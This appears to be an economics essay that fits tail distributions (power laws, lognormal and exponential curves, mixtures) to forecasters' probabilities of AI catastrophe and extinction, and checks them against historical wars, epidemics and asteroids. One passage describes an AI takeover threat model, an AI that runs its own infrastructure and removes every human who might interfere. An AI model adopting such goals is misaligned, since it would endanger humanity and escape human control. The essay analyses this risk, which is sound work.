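An untested number can still be useful when the conclusion doesn't depend on its exact value. The extinction ratio must lie between 0 and 1. If the 2026 expert panel is right that AI has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2050, expected mortality from such catastrophes is between about 0.2% (if each kills barely a tenth of humanity) and 2% (if each kills everyone). A policy that is justified at both ends of this range is justified whatever the extinction ratio is. The range still depends on the 2% forecast, and replacing that with the highest and lowest forecasts wouldn't guarantee a range that contains the truth, because most forecasters could share the same bias.

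A break-even test relies on the forecasts even less. The economist first works out how large the risk must be for a policy to pay, and only then compares the result with what forecasters believe. Suppose the $1,000 programme would remove a tenth of the risk of extinction by 2100, written p. Counting only extinction, and treating everyone alive today as exposed to the whole risk, the programme breaks even when

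0.1 × p × $10,000,000 = $1,000, so p = 0.1%

The AI experts' median in the tournament was 3%, so the programme would be worth its cost even if they had overestimated the risk almost thirtyfold. The superforecasters' 0.38% leaves a much smaller margin, and the 0.088% from their best scorers is just below the break-even probability. Clancy applied a similar test to engineered pandemics, and the result for extinction also depended on which group one believed.

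Point estimates require far more accurate forecasts. The expert panel's 2% implies a 1 in 11,500 chance of extinction by 2050 under the lowest of the tournament's ratios for that year, and a 1 in 230 chance under the highest. An economist can use either figure in a model to calculate an exact safety budget, but outcomes so far give no reason to prefer either ratio.

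## Choosing a tail shape when only two points are known

An economist who trusts both of a forecaster's answers still has to decide how to distribute probability across the death tolls between the two points. The tournament superforecasters' medians for 2100 are 2.13% for AI catastrophe and 0.38% for AI extinction. This leaves 1.75% for AI catastrophes with survivors, but doesn't show how many people those catastrophes would kill.

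When statisticians question an expert, her few statements can't identify her probability distribution uniquely (Oakley and O'Hagan, 2007). Analysts usually pick a convenient family of distributions and fit one member of it to her statements. This forces her beliefs into that family and ignores other distributions that would fit equally well. *Nonparametric elicitation for heavy-tailed prior distributions*, by Gosling, Oakley and O'Hagan, instead treats the expert's distribution as an unknown to estimate.

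### Bounds that need no curve

Some conclusions hold for every possible curve. Let m be the average share of humanity killed in catastrophes that leave survivors. Then

expected mortality = S(1) + (S(0.1) − S(1)) × m

Extinction kills everyone, so its whole probability counts, while the probability of a survivable catastrophe counts only in proportion to m. Since m must lie between 0.1 and 1, the medians that Hadshar reports for superforecasters give these illustrative limits:

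lowest: 0.38% + 1.75% × 0.1 = 0.56%

highest: 0.38% + 1.75% × 1 = 2.13%

With 8 billion people, that is an average of between 44 million and 170 million deaths. The tournament's AI experts gave 12% for catastrophe and 3% for extinction, which puts the limits at 3.9% and 12%.

The lower limit is always (0.1 + 0.9r) times the upper one, so the ratio between them depends only on the extinction ratio r. With the superforecasters' r for 2100, the upper limit is almost four times the lower. It is about nine times the lower when r is 0.01 and less than twice the lower when r is 0.5, so the shape of the curve matters little to someone who expects most AI catastrophes to end in extinction.

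Economists who study inflation have worked on the same problem with better data. The New York Fed's consumer survey asks people to spread their probability over ten ranges of inflation, and analysts commonly fit a beta curve (a flexible curve between two limits) to each response and take its average. Almuzara, Crump and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Survey Density Forecasts*, object that many other curves match the same answers, so analysts get a single average only because they chose the beta family. They calculate the highest and lowest averages that any reasonably smooth curve could give. One respondent's answers allowed an average from 1.2% to 3.4%. Requiring a smooth curve narrowed the range to 2.13% to 2.39%, and the fitted beta curve gave 2.42%, just outside it. Across about 141,000 responses, the beta average fell inside the smooth range 71.5% of the time, or 11.9% of the time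 under the strictest smoothness rule.

A similar restriction helps with AI. Suppose a larger survivable disaster is never more likely than a smaller one, so that a death toll of 40–50% is no more likely than one of 30–40%. The deadliest curve that obeys this rule spreads the 1.75% evenly between a tenth of humanity and all of it, which makes m 0.55. The upper limit then drops from 2.13% to

0.38% + 1.75% × 0.55 = 1.34%

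The AI experts' upper limit drops from 12% to about 8%. Someone who thinks that an AI able to kill half of humanity would usually go on to kill nearly everyone would have reason to reject the rule, because they should expect more disasters that kill 95% of people than disasters that kill 50%.

### A power law through the two points

The most popular way to get a single number is a power law, in which every tenfold increase in severity divides the probability by the same factor:

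S(x) = S(0.1) × (10x)^(−a)

At x = 1 this becomes S(1) = S(0.1) × 10^(−a), so the two answers determine the tail exponent:

a = log₁₀(S(0.1) / S(1))

For superforecasters a is log₁₀(2.13/0.38), or 0.75. Expected mortality from catastrophes is a tenth of S(0.1) plus the area under the curve from 0.1 to 1, which works out as

0.1 × S(0.1) × [1 + (10^(1−a) − 1) / (1 − a)]

With an exponent of 0.75, the fraction in the brackets is 0.78/0.25, or about 3.1, and expected mortality is 0.1 × 2.13% × 4.1 = 0.88%. The AI experts' exponent is log₁₀(12/3) = 0.60. Their fraction is 1.5/0.398, or about 3.8, and their expected mortality is 0.1 × 12% × 4.8 = 5.7%. In both cases the average survivable catastrophe kills a little under a third of humanity. (If a is exactly 1, the fraction becomes the natural logarithm of 10, about 2.3.)

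These results depend on how we treat impossible events, because the formula gives some probability to death tolls above 100% of the population. With the superforecasters' exponent, it puts a probability of 0.23% on disasters that kill at least twice as many people as exist. The calculation above counts everything beyond 100% as extinction, so these disasters contribute about 60% of the 0.38% extinction probability. They could represent disasters with more than enough force to kill everyone, but nobody has measured how much excess force an AI disaster would have. Capping deaths at 100% also keeps the average finite, because an uncapped power law has an infinite average when its exponent is 1 or less, and both groups' exponents for 2100 are below 1.

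*The Curve of AI death*, a post by someone who runs prediction markets on AI disasters, argues for a power law as the starting assumption.

*The curve of AI death* argues that plagues, wars and financial crises all follow such curves, so AI deaths probably will too, though perhaps a "spikier" one. The author doubts that arguments about doom are strong enough to justify a nearly binary curve, on which a few people die in self-driving cars and then everyone dies at once.

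Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, also offers a theoretical model, in which an AI system stays safe until some quantity, such as its computing power, crosses a critical level and the system jumps to a new state. In one version, the size of the jump grows with the square root of the overshoot past that level. If harm grows with the square of the jump, it is proportional to the overshoot, so harm follows a power law only if the overshoot does. Using the model to choose a tail shape for death tolls therefore requires knowing the tail shape for overshoots, and nobody has data on either. The model also puts no upper limit on losses.

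Other evidence about the extinction ratio gives very different exponents. The last column of this illustrative table shows the average share of humanity killed in a catastrophe, with extinction included.

| Source of the ratio | Extinction ratio | Exponent | Average share killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, early 2025 (95% loss) | 0.50 | 0.31 | 67% |
| AI experts, 2100 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 48% |
| Superforecasters, 2100 | 0.18 | 0.75 | 41% |
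| Superforecasters, 2050 | 0.04 | 1.39 | 25% |
| Superforecasters, 2030 | 0.01 | 2.00 | 19% |
| Best-scoring superforecasters, 2050 | 0.004 | 2.36 | 17% |

The exponents run from about 0.3 to 2.4. Over that range, the extinction ratio changes more than a hundredfold, but the average share killed changes only fourfold because it can't fall below 10%, however large the exponent. If an economist starts from the 2026 expert panel's 2% chance of a catastrophe by 2050, the tournament's ratios for that year give an expected mortality between 0.34% (best-scoring superforecasters) and 0.90% (all AI experts). This is much narrower than the 0.2% to 2% range that holds for any ratio and any curve, but only because the economist has assumed a power law.

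Seven tournament forecasters in Grilo's *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* (2024) gave AI extinction zero probability. A power law can match a positive probability of catastrophe and a zero probability of extinction only if its exponent is infinite. That would mean every catastrophe kills exactly a tenth of humanity, which few of the seven can have believed.

### Curves that never quite reach extinction

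Instead of counting everything beyond 100% as extinction, an economist could cut the power law off at 100% and rescale what is left:

S(x) = S(0.1) × [(10x)^(−a) − 10^(−a)] / [1 − 10^(−a)]

At x = 1 this truncated power law is zero for every exponent. It gives extinction no mass, so the superforecasters' 0.38% can't help to determine a, and the economist has to get the exponent from somewhere else. The average share killed is

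[a / (a − 1)] × [10^(a−1) − 1] / [10^a − 1]

With the earlier exponent of 0.75, this is 28%, and expected mortality is 2.13% × 0.28 = 0.61%. That is almost a third below the capped version's 0.88%, and the entire difference comes from dropping extinction.

The truncated curve can match both answers only if almost every catastrophe is a near-extinction. The tournament's definition of extinction allows up to 5,000 survivors, so the curve gives extinction some probability. But for that probability to be 0.38%, the exponent would have to be about minus 300,000, and the average catastrophe would leave only about 25,000 people alive.

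A gentler ceiling works better. Taleb (2016), in *Stochastic Tail Exponent For Asymmetric Power Laws*, describes one that he and Pasquale Cirillo used for deaths in war, which also can't exceed the world's population. They apply the power law to an unlimited quantity y and use a logarithm to squeeze it below the ceiling. For severities between 0.1 and 1 the conversion is

y = 0.1 − ln((1 − x) / 0.9)

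As x approaches 1, y grows without limit. An event with y = 1, which the capped power law would count as extinction, becomes a disaster that kills 63% of humanity, and one with y = 2 becomes a disaster that kills 87%. The tournament's 5,000 survivors correspond to a y of about 14.3, or 143 times the starting value of 0.1. To leave 0.38% beyond that point, the exponent must be

log₁₀(2.13/0.38) / log₁₀(143) = 0.75 / 2.155 = 0.35

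Numerical integration gives an expected mortality of 1.21%. Both versions use a power law and match the superforecasters' answers, but changing how the curve meets the ceiling raises expected mortality by more than a third and halves the exponent. Readers therefore can't interpret an exponent unless the economist also says how the curve ends.

Beta curves are a natural choice for shares because they stay between 0 and 1. But a beta curve gives no probability to any single point, including 1, as *A general class of zero-or-one inflated beta regression models* (2011) explains. Fitting its two parameters also requires two facts about survivable disasters, such as their average severity and how widely they vary, and the tournament provides neither. Martin and Pindyck's curve for pandemics is a beta curve that requires only one such fact, but it also gives no probability to extinction.

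### Lognormal and exponential curves

A lognormal curve, on which the logarithm of severity follows the normal bell curve, has two parameters: μ, the average of log severity, and σ, its standard deviation. It also needs the probability p that any AI disaster happens at all:

S(x) = p × [1 − Φ((ln x − μ) / σ)]

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Two answers can't determine three numbers, so the economist has to supply p.

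If some disaster, however small, is certain, then the severities with a 2.13% and a 0.38% chance of being exceeded lie 2.03 and 2.67 standard deviations above the middle of the bell curve. The natural logarithm of severity rises by 2.30 between a tenth of humanity and all of it, so σ is 2.30/0.64, or about 3.6. The middle of the curve is then at about 0.00007 of humanity, or 550,000 deaths. By choosing this curve, the economist assumes an even chance that AI will cause a disaster that kills more than half a million people by 2100, which no superforecaster forecast.

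On an exponential curve, each extra percentage point of severity lowers the probability by the same proportion:

S(x) = S(0.1) × e^(−λ(x − 0.1)), with λ = ln(2.13/0.38) / 0.9 = 1.92

The table compares these curves with the capped power law, again counting everything beyond 100% as extinction. All of them pass through both of the superforecasters' answers. The last column extends each curve down to a disaster that kills 1% of humanity, or 80 million people.

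| Curve | Average share killed when some survive | Expected mortality | Implied chance that at least 1% die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 28% | 0.88% | 11.9% |
| Lognormal, disaster certain | 30% | 0.90% | 8.3% |
| Lognormal, 10% chance of any disaster | 31% | 0.92% | 5.7% |
| Lognormal, 3% chance of any disaster | 35% | 1.00% | 3.0% |
| Exponential | 43% | 1.13% | 2.5% |

The exponential curve has the thinnest tail but the highest expected mortality. The power law drops steeply just after 10% mortality and then flattens, while the exponential curve falls more evenly and so leaves more probability on disasters that kill half of humanity or more. Thin tails usually make disasters seem less serious, and Weitzman, in *GHG Targets as Insurance Against Catastrophic Climate Damages*, asks how badly a thin-tailed distribution of extreme temperatures could mislead an economic assessment of climate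 change. But a thin tail makes extinction look unlikely only when an economist extends it from smaller disasters, and here the forecasters have fixed the probability of extinction at 0.38%.

Expected mortality differs by less than a third across the table, but the values in the last column differ almost fivefold. A third threshold question, at 1%, would quickly rule out some of these curves, but a question about the death of half of humanity would bear more directly on expected mortality. The power law gives a disaster of that size a 0.64% chance, and the exponential curve gives it a 0.99% chance.

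### A separate mass at extinction

All the curves in the table treat extinction as a larger version of the disasters that kill a tenth of humanity. If extinction would come about differently, it makes more sense to model it separately. *Inflated Beta Distributions* (2007) provides the standard tool, which combines a smooth curve between 0 and 1 with separate probabilities for exactly 0 (here, no disaster) and exactly 1 (extinction).

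The superforecasters' 0.38% then goes straight into the mass at extinction and has no influence on the rest of the curve. Suppose survivable disasters follow a truncated power law with an exponent of 2. The formula for the average share killed gives 2 × 9/99, or 18%, so expected mortality is

0.38% + 1.75% × 0.18 = 0.70%

An exponent of 1 for survivable disasters would give 0.83%, and an exponent of 3 would give 0.64%. If a single power law with an exponent of 2 described all disasters, including extinction, the chance of extinction would be only 0.02%, a hundredth of 2.13%. In the mixture, nearly all of the 0.38% comes from something other than an ordinary disaster that escalated.

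The mixture suits people who expect a superintelligent AI to kill either everyone or no one. A single power law can give them impossible probabilities. For example, someone who gives extinction a 10% chance and applies an exponent of 2 would have to give catastrophe a 1,000% chance. Power laws often fit data that combine many kinds of event, and a takeover by one AI system may not resemble such data. The mixture's weakness is that the shape of its survivable part is a guess, since forecasters' two answers determine only that part's total probability.

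Working through specific disasters might produce better guesses. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) separate how often AI disasters happen from how much each one destroys, and argue that nobody can specify the second without "knowing something about what could go wrong". They want teams to write detailed disaster stories and insurance underwriters, working independently of the writers, to estimate the probability and losses of each. The US terrorism insurance programme already does something similar. In 2024 it asked insurers to estimate their losses from a hypothetical car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta. Stories about AI disasters that kill a fifth or a half of humanity could supply some evidence about m, although the writers can still miss disasters nobody has imagined.

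### Extending the curve below a tenth of humanity

If one power law described AI disasters of every size, forecasts of small disasters would reveal the exponent, and forecasters are probably better at judging those. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 expert panel makes a rough test possible, with its 62% for an event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050 and its 2% for a catastrophe by then. A tenth of humanity is 800 million people, or 16 million times 50, so a power law through both answers has the exponent

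log₁₀(62/2) / log₁₀(16,000,000) = 1.49 / 7.20 = 0.21

Extending this curve to extinction gives a ratio of 0.62, far above any of the tournament's ratios. The tournament's 2050 ratios range from 0.004 to 0.22, and matching them requires exponents between 0.66 and 2.4.

The 62% includes events that meet only the dollar criterion, so it is an upper limit on the chance of 50 deaths, which makes the mismatch worse. If the chance of 50 deaths were 20%, the exponent would fall to 0.14.

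A fairer test uses the expected number of disasters, because a probability can't rise above 100% but the number of small disasters can keep growing. In the model that Carpenter and colleagues use as their starting point, disasters arrive at random at a steady rate. A 62% chance of at least one then means an average of −ln(1 − 0.62), or 0.97 events, and a 2% chance means an average of 0.02. With these averages, the exponent rises only to 0.23. If an economist instead started from the panel's 2% and extended the curve down to smaller disasters with an exponent of 0.66, the lowest from the tournament for 2050, the result would be about 1,100 AI disasters with at least 50 deaths by 2050, or roughly 45 a year. The median expert expects about one in total by then.

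No single exponent fits the medians from these groups. The curve has to be nearly flat over most of the range from 50 deaths to 800 million, and much steeper after that. A mixture of causes could produce this shape, but so could forecasters paying little attention to the size of the death toll.

The panel's forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress don't help, because the survey asked about the smaller event without specifying a scenario. Its 62% for that event is probably too high for slow progress and too low for rapid progress. Combining it with the panel's forecasts of a catastrophe by 2050, 1% under slow progress and 5% under rapid progress, would give exponents of 0.25 and 0.15.

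Other forecasts also mix units of severity. *Probability of AI caused disaster* collects two Metaculus questions about AI malfunctions before 2032. Forecasters gave 80% to a malfunction that kills 100 people or does $1 billion of damage, and 25% to one that kills 1,000 people or does $200 billion of damage. These probabilities correspond to averages of 1.61 and 0.29 events. The exponent is 0.75 if severity is measured in deaths, which rise tenfold between the questions, and 0.32 if it is measured in dollars, which rise two hundredfold.

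The panel's question treats 50 deaths and $100 billion as equivalent, which implies $2 billion per death. The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues puts a million deaths in the same category as $100 billion, or $100,000 per death. They warn that their thresholds for different kinds of harm may not be equivalent. Until a survey asks about deaths alone, forecasts of small AI disasters are poor evidence about the exponent for large ones.

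### Averaging over uncertain exponents

An economist who can't choose between exponents may be tempted to use their average. That understates the risk. Suppose exponents of 0.3 and 2.4 are equally likely to be right and the chance of a catastrophe is 2.13% either way. This illustration uses the capped power law:

| Exponent | Chance of extinction | Expected mortality |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.07% | 1.43% |
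| 2.4 | 0.008% | 0.36% |
| Average of the two results | 0.54% | 0.90% |
| 1.35 (the average exponent) | 0.10% | 0.55% |

Using the average exponent makes the chance of extinction less than a fifth of what it should be, because 10^(−a) falls steeply at first and then levels off as a increases. Lowering the exponent from 1.35 to 0.3 adds almost a full percentage point to the chance of extinction. Raising it to 2.4 can subtract at most 0.10 points, because the chance at 1.35 is only 0.10%. The average exponent also understates the chance at every other severity above 0.1, so it understates expected mortality, which is the area under the curve.

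The averaged curve isn't a power law. Just above a tenth of humanity it falls as if the exponent were 1.35, but near extinction it falls as if the exponent were 0.32, because almost all the remaining probability comes from the curve with the lower exponent. Uncertainty about a model's parameters makes extremes more likely in the combined forecast, an effect Weitzman (2009) calls "tail fattening" in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*. Taleb proves that the average loss rises with uncertainty about the exponent when all the possible exponents are above 1. For losses with a ceiling, he finds the same effect in the range that matters for war deaths, and it is especially strong for exponents near a half, which is close to the AI experts' 0.60.

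Averaging exponents is the same as taking the geometric mean of the extinction ratios, which is zero if any ratio is zero. Seven of the tournament's forecasters gave extinction no chance, so the average exponent would be infinite. If all the forecasters' probabilities were averaged instead, including those seven would lower the estimated risk of extinction by only about 4%.

An economist should average exponents only when they are competing estimates of the same quantity. The superforecasters' exponents for 2030 and 2100 describe different periods, and both could be right, so averaging them would be a mistake.

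Slow and rapid AI progress are genuine alternatives, and averaging over them works in the same way. Suppose rapid progress has a 25% chance, which makes the panel's two conditional forecasts for 2050 average out to its overall 2%:

0.25 × 5% + 0.75 × 1% = 2%

Suppose also that the exponent is 0.6 with rapid progress and 2 with slow progress. The chance of extinction by 2050 is then

0.25 × 5% × 10^(−0.6) + 0.75 × 1% × 10^(−2) = 0.32%

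The weighted average of the exponents is 1.65, and applying it to the overall 2% would give 0.045%, a seventh as much. Rapid progress accounts for a quarter of the scenarios but nearly all of the extinction risk, so the result depends heavily on the weight given to it.

The panel never supplied that weight. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that the survey asked what percentage of panelists would say in 2030 that progress had been rapid, which is different from the probability that it will have been. The organisers corrected their wording but maintained that their main findings stand. Working backwards from the medians, as was done for the 25% above, gives similar weights for 2030 and 2050 but 37.5% for 2100. All three should be the same, since the scenarios describe progress up to 2030 whatever the date of the catastrophe.

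## What wars, epidemics and asteroids suggest about the tail

Wars, famines and epidemics have killed large shares of humanity. An economist who has only two probabilities from forecasters about AI could use those disasters to estimate the shape of the curve between the two. This works only if a curve fits past disasters well and AI disasters would resemble them.

### A count of past catastrophes

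Jacob Steinhardt's *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* combines Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and forced labour, and divides each death toll by the world population when the event began. It lists 85 events that killed at least 0.1% of humanity. Of these, 17 (eight famines, five wars and four epidemics) killed at least 1% in less than a decade. Eleven of those 17 have happened since 1500, a rate of about 0.02 a year.

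Above 1%, Steinhardt found that frequency was roughly proportional to 1/r, where r is the share of humanity killed. This is a power law with an exponent of 1, so events that kill 10% should happen a tenth as often as events that kill 1%, or 0.002 times a year. Over the 74 years from 2026 to 2100, the chance of at least one would be

1 − e^(−0.002 × 74) ≈ 14%

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 expert panel gave a 10% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, which is close to what the historical rate of 0.002 a year implies. But that rate is based on only about one such event since 1500, so the true rate could easily be several times higher or lower.

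The 1/r rule can't hold all the way to extinction. It implies an extinction every 5,000 years on average, or about 60 in the roughly 300,000 years our species has existed. Our survival is weaker evidence against the rule than it seems, because only survivors can look back and count, and the rate since 1500 may not apply to prehistory. Even so, the curve must bend downwards somewhere above 10% of humanity killed, at least for the dangers people faced in the past. The rule also fits the count of smaller disasters poorly. It predicts 0.2 events a year that kill at least 0.1% of humanity, but Steinhardt counted 0.08, either because historians missed many of the smaller disasters or because the true curve is lognormal.

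### Fits to wars and epidemics

Researchers have studied wars most. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, examined 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 and fitted a power law to the 51 with at least 7,061 battle deaths. The exponent of 1.53 describes the probability of a war of exactly a given size. Subtracting one gives 0.53, the exponent for the probability of a war at least that large. *Toward a Unified Understanding of Casualty Distributions in Human Conflict* (2019) cites other studies of whole wars, with exponents of about 0.5 to 0.7 after the same subtraction.

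With exponents this low, the very largest wars dominate the total. The median war between states killed 7,900 people in battle and the Second World War killed 16.6 million, according to *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (2025). Clauset's model gives a 43% chance per century of another war at least that large. He also extended it to a war with a billion battle deaths and got a median wait of 1,339 years, as Nautilus' *Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile* reports. Extending the curve once more, to 8 billion deaths, shows where it stops making sense:

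8^(−0.53) = 0.33

One in three wars that killed a billion people would have to kill everyone, though armies need living soldiers, and people to feed and supply them.

The evidence on epidemics is weaker. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) estimates an exceedance exponent of about 0.62 from 72 epidemics since 429 BC, but the standard error is so large that the data are compatible with anything from about 0.4 to 1.7. *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (Corral, 2020) reanalyses the same epidemics, gets 0.34, and finds that a lognormal curve fits equally well. The list of epidemics also has large gaps. Between 735 and 1485 it includes only the Black Death, which killed about 35% of humanity by Corral's figures and a fifth by Astral Codex Ten's.

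Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, used better records, from 1600 to 1945, and found an exponent of 0.71. They measured deaths per year as a share of world population, because total deaths have a ceiling and they wanted to avoid assuming anything about the curve near it. Their exponent therefore doesn't translate directly into severity. In a conference abstract, Marani and colleagues nonetheless estimated that a pandemic killing most of humanity, far larger than any epidemic in their data, should now occur on average at least once every 12,000 years, even if a vaccine takes only a year to develop.

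### Cirillo and Taleb's ceiling

In *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, Cirillo and Taleb (2015) applied the logarithmic ceiling that Taleb described in 2016 to 565 conflicts since AD 1 with more than 3,000 deaths each. They scaled the death tolls to today's population, converted each one into a number with no upper limit, and fitted a curve with a power-law tail and an exponent of 0.63. Converting that curve back into deaths gives a finite average, which they call the shadow mean. For conflicts with at least 145,000 deaths, the shadow mean is 36.9 million, about twice the average of the recorded tolls, because it includes enormous wars that could have happened but haven't.

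The method caps a war's deaths at the world's population, but the data can't show whether the formula for that cap is right, because the conversion changes even the largest recorded tolls only slightly. It raises the toll of the worst conflict on the list, the wars of the Three Kingdoms in China, from 19% of humanity to 21%. Corral found that it changes the toll of the deadliest epidemic from 137.5 million to 138.7 million. The shape of the curve near extinction therefore comes from the formula rather than from historical data.

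The table shows how much this matters. It gives the chance that a disaster that kills at least a tenth of humanity kills at least half, or everyone. The last two columns differ in how they treat the ceiling. One counts any death toll above 100% of the population as extinction, and the other uses Cirillo and Taleb's conversion and counts 5,000 survivors as extinction. The figures are illustrative and assume a population of 8 billion.

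| Data | Exponent | Kills half or more | Kills everyone, capped at 100% | Kills everyone, converted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemics with over 33,000 deaths | 0.34 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| Wars between states since 1823 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| Epidemics with over 200,000 deaths | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| All conflicts since AD 1 | 0.63 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| Catastrophes of all kinds above 1% | 1 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.007 |
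| Epidemics, lognormal curve | none | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.006 |

The chance of killing half of humanity varies about threefold between the fits. The conversion hardly changes this chance, which falls from 0.36 to 0.31 for all conflicts. The chance of killing everyone varies about 75-fold across the last two columns.

### Grilo's argument that the tail thins out

Vasco Grilo thinks even these curves are too flat near total loss. In *Can a conflict cause human extinction?* (2024), Grilo looked at the share of humanity killed in conflicts each year from 1400 to 2000. In the worst year, just under 1% died. Deadlier years become rarer gradually up to about 0.1%, and very fast beyond that. Grilo notes that we should expect the tail to thin because deaths can't exceed the population.

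To measure the effect, Grilo fitted power laws to smaller and smaller groups of the deadliest years and extended each one to extinction:

| Years included | Chance of extinction per year |
|---|---|
| Deadliest 48% | about 0.01% |
| Those above about 0.1% of humanity killed | about 0.001% |
| Deadliest 32 years | 0.0000000009% |

Grilo puts most weight on the last row, because the deadliest years are the closest to extinction, and concludes that the risk of extinction from conflict is astronomically low. Other research also suggests that tails tend to thin. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, quoted in *Rah Power Laws*, reports that in ten of twelve data sets he and his colleagues examined, a power law was plausible only with an added factor that makes the largest events exponentially rarer.

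But the last row has a weak basis. In each of the 32 deadliest years, war killed between roughly 0.6% and 1% of humanity. Grilo therefore extends a curve from data spanning less than a factor of two to an event a hundred times larger. The deadliest of these years fall in the early seventeenth century, during the Thirty Years' War, and successive years of one war are not independent evidence. Their rank also depends on a correction for missing records, which multiplies recorded deaths in the 1620s by about twelve. Grilo based the correction on guesses by Peter Brecke, who compiled the data and described his guesses as not much better than wild. Without the correction, the deadliest years would be in the two world wars.

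Grilo's estimate also faces the objection that Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg raised against calculated probabilities, that the model behind it may be wrong. Suppose someone is 99% confident in Grilo's last row and gives 1% to the first, which corresponds to about 0.0124% a year. The overall chance of extinction is then about

0.01 × 0.0124% = 0.000124% a year

This is more than 100,000 times the figure in the last row, and nearly all of it comes from the model the person thinks is probably wrong. Uncertainty about the exponent raises the estimate in the same way.

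Grilo's results vary widely. Grilo fitted 111 families of curves to the deadliest tenth of years. The median family gave extinction no chance, while the 95th percentile gave it about 5% a year. Grilo rightly rejects the 5%, because humanity would then have had about a 1 in 28 trillion chance of surviving from 1400 to 2000. But at 0.0124% a year that chance is 93%, so survival is no evidence against the lower figure. Grilo also argues that weapons improved throughout the period and that only extraordinary evidence could justify raising the estimate by many orders of magnitude. But nuclear weapons existed for only the last 55 of the 601 years, and nobody has fought a large nuclear war, so the data can't show how these weapons affect the tail.

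### Asteroids

Asteroids are the only one of these hazards whose severity distribution scientists can estimate from observation and physics, and the observations keep improving. In 2005 the US Congress told NASA to find at least 90% of near-Earth objects 140 metres or larger. Once astronomers find a dangerous object, they can track it individually. For example, the estimated chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth peaked at 3% in February 2025, before scientists declared it no longer a threat.

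By the odds that Chevalier cites, an asteroid strike that might bring civilization down is 35 times rarer than a local mass-casualty strike. These odds are for kinds of damage rather than shares of humanity killed, so they don't yield an exponent for deaths, but they do allow a rough check on forecasters. Over 74 years, the larger strike's 1 in 700,000 a year adds up to about 0.01%. The 2022 tournament's superforecasters gave 0.05% for a catastrophe by 2100 from all non-human causes, which include volcanic eruptions as well as asteroids. The two figures are at least compatible, but those forecasters could look up measured rates, and there are none for AI disasters.

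### Whether AI disasters would resemble past ones

AI misuse and accidents would probably kill people through war or disease, so an economist can reasonably use the exponents from past wars and epidemics to estimate their death tolls, though new weapons might make the tail flatter than it has been.

This narrows expected mortality considerably. Suppose survivable AI catastrophes follow a power law cut off at 100%, with an exponent between 0.34 and 1, the range in the table of wars and epidemics. The average survivable catastrophe then kills between 26% and 34% of humanity. With the superforecasters' probabilities for 2100, 0.38% for extinction and 1.75% for catastrophes with survivors, expected mortality is between

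0.38% + 1.75% × 0.26 = 0.83%

and

0.38% + 1.75% × 0.34 = 0.97%

The 32 deadliest years in Grilo's analysis imply a far steeper exponent of about 4.4. If that exponent applied to whole catastrophes, the average survivable one would kill 13% of humanity, and expected mortality would be 0.61%. Without any assumption about the curve, expected mortality could be anywhere from 0.56% to 2.13%. History therefore helps us estimate the middle of the severity distribution, as long as most survivable AI catastrophes would resemble past disasters.

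Wars and epidemics usually stop before killing everyone, but an AI takeover might not. Steinhardt looked at why predators and diseases rarely exterminate a species. When prey becomes scarce, predators starve and the prey recovers, and a pathogen that kills too many of its hosts has nowhere left to spread. Extinction becomes more likely when the attacker doesn't depend on its victim, as when humans hunted large mammals to extinction because they had other food. An AI that relied on people to run its power stations and chip factories would have a reason to stop killing them. An AI that could run them itself wouldn't have that reason, and if its goal required removing every human who might interfere, human deaths wouldn't slow it down as they slow an epidemic. Wars also end because one side surrenders or the victor has what it wanted, but neither would necessarily satisfy such an AI.

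Steinhardt sees AI as something that copies itself, adapts quickly and may coordinate better than people do. He expects it to add 10 percentage points to a 25-year base rate of 5% for catastrophes that kill a tenth of humanity. The added 10 points reflect his judgment about how AI differs from past technologies, none of which has caused a disaster on this scale.

The probability of extinction depends even more on the comparison one chooses. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff collected several comparisons for the first 50 years of superhuman AI. The risk averages about 0.005% if AI is treated like other proposed extinction threats, such as asteroids and bioterrorism, but is 6.7% if AI is treated like the arrival of a much more capable species. Freitas-Groff also extrapolated from the severity of recorded AI incidents to 8 billion deaths and got at most about 0.1%, but called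 the fit "tenuous and poor". The historical record can't be used to choose between these figures because it contains no human extinctions. ÓhÉigeartaigh points out in *Extinction of the human species* that extinction would require events that were either very improbable in the past or entirely unprecedented. The probability of extinction therefore has to come from forecasters, or from arguments about what a powerful AI would want and be able to do.

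## Two earlier calibrations: engineered pandemics and climate damage

Economists have already turned answers to threshold questions into a distribution of losses for other dangers. Clancy used forecasts from the 2022 tournament to do this for engineered pandemics, and Pindyck (2018), in *The Social Cost of Carbon Revisited*, used a survey designed for the purpose to do it for climate change. They made different choices at nearly every step, so comparing them helps show which choices would matter for AI.

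### Yearly risks from dated forecasts

Clancy wanted to know whether faster science does more good than harm. In his model, an extra year of science makes people slightly richer and healthier decades later. It also causes a dangerous period to start a year earlier. During that period, small groups can engineer viruses deadlier than any natural one. To compare the two effects, he needed to estimate how much the dangerous period adds to a person's chance of dying each year.

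He started from these group medians:

| An engineered pathogen kills | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1% of humanity | Superforecasters | 0.25% | 1.5% | 4% |
| More than 1% of humanity | Biosecurity experts | 1.22% | 8% | 10.25% |
| More than 10% | Superforecasters | no figure | no figure | 0.85% |
| More than 10% | Biosecurity experts | no figure | no figure | 4% |
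| Everyone | Superforecasters | no figure | no figure | 0.01% |
| Everyone | Biosecurity experts | no figure | no figure | 1% |

The tournament had only 14 biosecurity experts. The forecasts for 10% and for extinction come from the survey that followed it.

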